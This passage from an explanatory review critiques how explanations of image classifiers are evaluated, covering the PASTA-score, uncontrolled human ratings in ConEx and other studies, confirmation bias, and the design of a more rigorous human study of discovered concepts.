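The program in the last column is called the PASTA-score. For a heatmap, it lays the map over the photo and feeds the result to the image encoder of CLIP or a similar model. For a concept explanation, it writes the most important concepts as text and feeds them to the text encoder. A small network then estimates the most common human rating from the resulting vector and the predicted class. Kazmierczak and colleagues tested the program on photos and explanation methods that were not used in training.

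The program does not receive the classifier's activations, and for concept explanations it does not receive the photo either. If the explanation for a cat photo lists whiskers that are out of view, the program cannot detect the mistake. It can only learn which kinds of explanation people tend to rate highly.

The researchers also compared PASTA-scores with an earlier benchmark of three heatmap methods and called the rankings consistent. Both rankings put the same method last, but the benchmark ranks RISE first, while the PASTA-score is slightly higher for Grad-CAM (3.15 against 3.11).

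A program like this is useful because it applies one standard to any number of explanations, without the time and expense of recruiting people for each comparison. The researchers used it to compare four sizes of CLIP and found that heatmaps based on activations scored lower on the larger models. But if developers start to optimise for the score, its errors will no longer average out.

Kazmierczak and colleagues demonstrated this with RISE, which covers random parts of a photo and gives more weight to the patterns that keep the class score high. They mixed the PASTA-score into the weights:

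w = λ · (PASTA-score) + (1 − λ) · (class score)

For a photo labelled "home or hotel", raising λ from 0 to 1 increased the PASTA-score from 4.13 to 4.32 but cut the measured faithfulness from 0.098 to 0.033. The heatmap marked new areas and left out others. For a photo of a Renaissance building, the PASTA-score rose from 2.82 to 3.15, and faithfulness hardly changed. Two photos can't show how often faithfulness falls. But at λ = 1 the classifier affects the heatmap only through the class it predicted, so any remaining faithfulness is largely due to chance. The researchers warn that this setting may not give useful explanations.

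They also tried a milder approach, choosing the existing heatmap with the highest PASTA-score for each photo. The chosen heatmaps had an average faithfulness of 0.063, compared with 0.058 for all the heatmaps. The researchers concluded that the program can make explanations more interpretable without making them less faithful. However, they used the PASTA-score both to choose the heatmaps and to measure their interpretability, so the measured improvement was guaranteed. People would have to rate the chosen heatmaps to confirm that they are more interpretable.

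In all these experiments, the program predicted answers to the first question, whether the explanation matches how the annotator would explain the class. This is a poor target for anyone who wants to find a model's faults. For example, a faithful explanation of the classifier that told huskies from wolves by the background points to the snow, but an annotator who would look at the muzzle should give it a low rating. A method optimised for high ratings on this question would learn to point to the muzzle.

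### Ratings with nothing to compare them to

A rating is also hard to interpret without knowing what a bad explanation would get. In *ConEx*, Elisha, Barkan and colleagues (2026) asked 58 people to rate sets of concepts for ten ImageNet classes on a ten-point scale. The averages were 8.3 for clarity, 7.9 for meaningfulness and 8.5 for correspondence to the class. *ConEx* presents these scores as confirmation that the concepts are useful to human auditors, but reports no ratings of random or mismatched sets.

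To see what such controls would add, suppose people also rated a deliberately bad set and a set that experts had chosen by hand. The rating r could then be expressed as a share of the distance between them:

(r − r_bad) / (r_expert − r_bad)

Suppose the expert set scored 9 for correspondence. If the bad set scored 3, ConEx's score of 8.5 would be 92% of the way from the bad set to the expert set. If the bad set scored 8, ConEx would be only halfway between them, and most of its 8.5 would come from people's general willingness to give high marks.

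Each criterion needs its own set of deliberately bad concepts. For clarity and meaningfulness, the set should consist of unrelated image regions, which would have to score far below 8.3 and 7.9 respectively. For correspondence, it could be another class's concepts, such as those of the golden retriever shown under the heading "green heron". "Floppy ears" is as clear under that heading as under the correct one, so the clarity rating should stay about the same while correspondence falls to near the bottom of the scale. If both ratings fell together, people were probably rating their overall impression on all three criteria.

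Even a good result on these controls would be weak evidence about the classifier, which has almost no part in choosing the concepts. ConEx gets its candidates by prompting GPT-4o for the attributes of each class, then keeps those that an image-segmentation program finds in enough photos. An untrained network could therefore receive nearly the same list and the same ratings. The 8.5 may mostly measure how well GPT-4o describes the appearance of a class such as golden retriever.

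*The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2026) shows that people can give high ratings without seeing any explanation. In the study, 104 people played blackjack with advice from a concept bottleneck model. Some saw only the suggested move. Others also saw the concepts behind it, such as the total value of their cards, and some of these could change the concepts with sliders or saw heatmaps as well. Afterwards, everyone rated the quality of the explanations on a standard questionnaire, scored from 0.2 to 1.

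Among people with an accurate model, the groups that received explanations gave average scores of 0.74 to 0.78, and the group that received none gave 0.74. That group also gave an average of 4.1 out of 5 to the statement "I understood the explanations within the context of my work". Its members may have treated the suggested move as an explanation, or rated the whole experience. Furby and colleagues think the scores were similar because each person saw only one version and had nothing to compare it with. If the researchers had left out the group without explanations, the score of 0.74 for concept explanations would have looked like a success.

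### Confidence and confirmation bias

People can also feel sure about an explanation that has misled them, as they did in the TCAV experiment with captions written into photos. For cabs, the networks relied mainly on the picture. But people who saw heatmaps for a network trained on reliable captions judged the caption more important than the picture. With a network trained on unreliable captions, they saw no clear difference in importance between the two.

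The answers also depended on the kind of heatmap. Whenever one of the two kinds led people to the right conclusion, the other did not. Two analysts using different heatmaps could therefore study the same network and very confidently reach opposite conclusions.

Confirmation bias is a likely contributor. Grobrügge and colleagues define it as favouring information that fits one's assumptions and disregarding what contradicts them. A heatmap of a captioned cab usually has bright pixels on both the car and the word, so people will notice whichever one they expect the network to use. The experiment's results fit this explanation but can't confirm it, because the researchers did not record what people expected beforehand. The heatmaps themselves may have been misleading instead.

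PASTA gives somewhat more direct evidence. Fifteen of the annotators also wrote down which parts of a photo made them recognise the class. They tended to give slightly higher ratings to concept explanations that shared words with their own descriptions. This is appropriate for the question about whether an explanation matches their own, but the same tendency appeared in the trust ratings, and sharing a viewer's words does not make an explanation more faithful. The effect is small, and annotators might both mention a concept and rate it highly because it is plainly visible in the photo.

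This bias can affect discovered concepts even more than heatmaps, because the viewer also has to name each concept. An analyst who expects a bird classifier to use beaks may label nine crops of heads "beak".

Agreement with a model can also rise without any gain in accuracy. Furby and colleagues asked 12 dermatology specialists and trainees to diagnose ten skin images each with the help of a model that diagnosed 70% of the images correctly. Participants who never adjusted the model's concepts agreed with its diagnosis 82% of the time. When participants did adjust concepts, they agreed with its original diagnosis 66% of the time. Yet the two groups were almost equally accurate, at 78% and 79%. The gap in agreement could have other causes, because the study was small and participants chose for themselves whether to adjust the concepts. Still, a researcher who used agreement to measure trust,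 and trust to measure explanation quality, would have ranked the two groups very differently from one who checked the diagnoses.

### How the design of a study shifts its result

Several common choices in study design make concepts look more understandable than they are. One is to suggest the label to participants, as O'Mahony and colleagues did. People readily approve names they would not have thought of themselves.

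Showing only the strongest examples has a similar effect, because it leaves out the images that would reveal a wrong name. Grobrügge et al. and Elisha et al. represented each concept by its ten most typical image segments. In a prediction task, though, this choice can lower the score, because people learn from extreme examples and may then have to judge ordinary ones.

Researchers can also select readable concepts before the study begins. ConEx drops any attribute that appears in fewer than 15% of a class's photos and requires concepts to overlap enough with the object. This removes vague or invisible attributes, so ratings go up. It would probably also remove the most interesting finding of HU-MCD, the human hands in photos of tailed frogs, because GPT-4o would have to list hands as an attribute of a frog and the hands would have to cover enough of the frog. Borowski and colleagues' comparison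 of random and hand-picked units suggests that this bias isn't always large.

The choice of participants also affects the average score. Grobrügge and colleagues excluded people who matched fewer than 20% of the image regions correctly, the rate they expected from guessing. This removes careless participants, but also careful ones to whom the concepts meant nothing. It raises the average even if nobody understands the concepts. If everyone guesses on 15 questions with five options each, the expected average is 20%. About 40% of people will get fewer than three right, and once they are removed, the rest will average 27%.

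That effect is much too small to explain HU-MCD's 70%, and since everyone saw all three methods, it should not have favoured any one much. The cut-off is also uncertain, because participants could select up to three options. If a question counted as correct whenever the right option was among three selected, someone who always picked three at random would score 60%, not 20%. The researchers also used attention checks, which detect carelessness more safely because they don't depend on how good the concepts are.

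Using few classes makes results look more certain than they are and can bias them in either direction. Elisha and colleagues repeated the matching task from the HU-MCD study, again with a ResNet50 and five classes per person. ACE scored 58%, up from 43% in the earlier study, and MCD scored 34%, up from 31%. The 15-point change for ACE is more than half of HU-MCD's 27-point lead over it. Differences in participants, settings and classes may all have contributed. Adding more people would not reduce the uncertainty that comes from the choice of classes, because they would all judge the same few.

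The classes in these studies also tend to be familiar. HU-MCD's ten included the airliner, the zebra, the golden retriever and the police van, whose parts nearly anyone can name. People agree on "wheel" much more easily than on a feature of a leaf or a skin lesion, so the results are probably too optimistic for specialised subjects. They can be too pessimistic if the participants lack vocabulary that the real users have. Dermatologists share the terms the dermatology model used, such as "plaque" and "scale", but most other people would struggle to name the same patterns.

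### What only people can judge

Despite all these problems with human judgement, automatic scores cannot replace it, because explanations are for people. An explanation that nobody can follow has failed, even if it reproduces every output of the network, and no calculation on the network's activations will reveal the failure. A program such as the PASTA-score can estimate whether people will understand an explanation, but it was trained on human ratings, and only new human ratings can show whether it still works on a new kind of explanation.

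Kazmierczak and colleagues argue that people are best at assessing whether an explanation is useful to them, while computed measures assess whether it fits the model's internal workings, which people can't observe. Jacovi and Goldberg likewise object to using human judgement to assess faithfulness. If human ratings and computed measures assess different things, the weak correlation between them in PASTA need not count against either. On this view, it is a mistake to ask annotators whether an explanation "can be trusted" and then treat their answers as information about the model.

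People are also unreliable judges of which questions matter. When Kazmierczak and colleagues asked annotators to rank the study's six questions by importance, they tended to put the ones that seemed easiest to answer near the top. They ranked highest the question of whether an explanation matched their own, on which an explanation that reveals something unexpected would score poorly.

### A better study

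A study that avoids these faults would not be especially expensive. It could compare three discovery methods on one trained classifier, using 50 randomly chosen classes. Half would be everyday objects, and half would come from a specialised subject such as plant families. The participants would include both botanists and other people. The researchers would draw 100 concepts at random from each method's full output, including the unimportant and ugly ones.

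The ratings would need three kinds of comparison. Running each method on an untrained copy of the classifier would show how much people can name when the network has learned nothing. Random groups of image regions would show how often people see a pattern where there is none. Groups based on human annotations would set a realistic upper limit. Participants would rate 100 concepts from each source, 800 in total, without knowing which source a concept came from.

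For each concept, twenty people would see a mixture of images that activate it strongly, moderately and barely, along with similar images that don't activate it. Each person would write a name for the concept or answer "nothing in common". At the ten cents per name that Wittenmayer and colleagues paid, the 16,000 answers would cost $1,600. The result would be the share of pairs of people who agree, including how often they agree that there is nothing to name.

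A second group would see new images for the same concept and choose among the most popular name, a broader one, a narrower one, the name of another concept from the same class, and "none of these". This would catch names that are acceptable but imprecise.

A third group would see only a name and predict which of two new images activates the concept more. In some pairs, the two images would activate it almost equally. In others, they would differ in a single property, such as the same bird with a blue or a brown breast. Half of the participants would unknowingly get the name of a different concept. The difference in accuracy between the two halves would measure how much the correct name helps, since people can often do better than chance by picking the image with the clearest object.

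To test whether the classifier uses the concept, the researchers would remove it from the activations and compare the effect with that of removing a random direction or subspace of the same size. This step would not involve participants. The researchers would ask participants to rate clarity and trust only at the end, to check whether the ratings predict any of the other results.

The researchers would decide in advance on the rules for excluding people, base them on attention checks unrelated to the concepts, and publish the results with and without the exclusions. They would calculate uncertainty over classes as well as people. Ideally, none of them would have invented any of the methods.

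The comparisons would also help explain mixed results. Suppose people agreed on names much more often for the trained classifier's concepts than for the untrained copy's, but the names did not improve predictions. The concepts would then be recognisable, but their names would be wrong about what activates them. If agreement were equally high for the untrained copy, the names would mostly describe similarities already in the photos.
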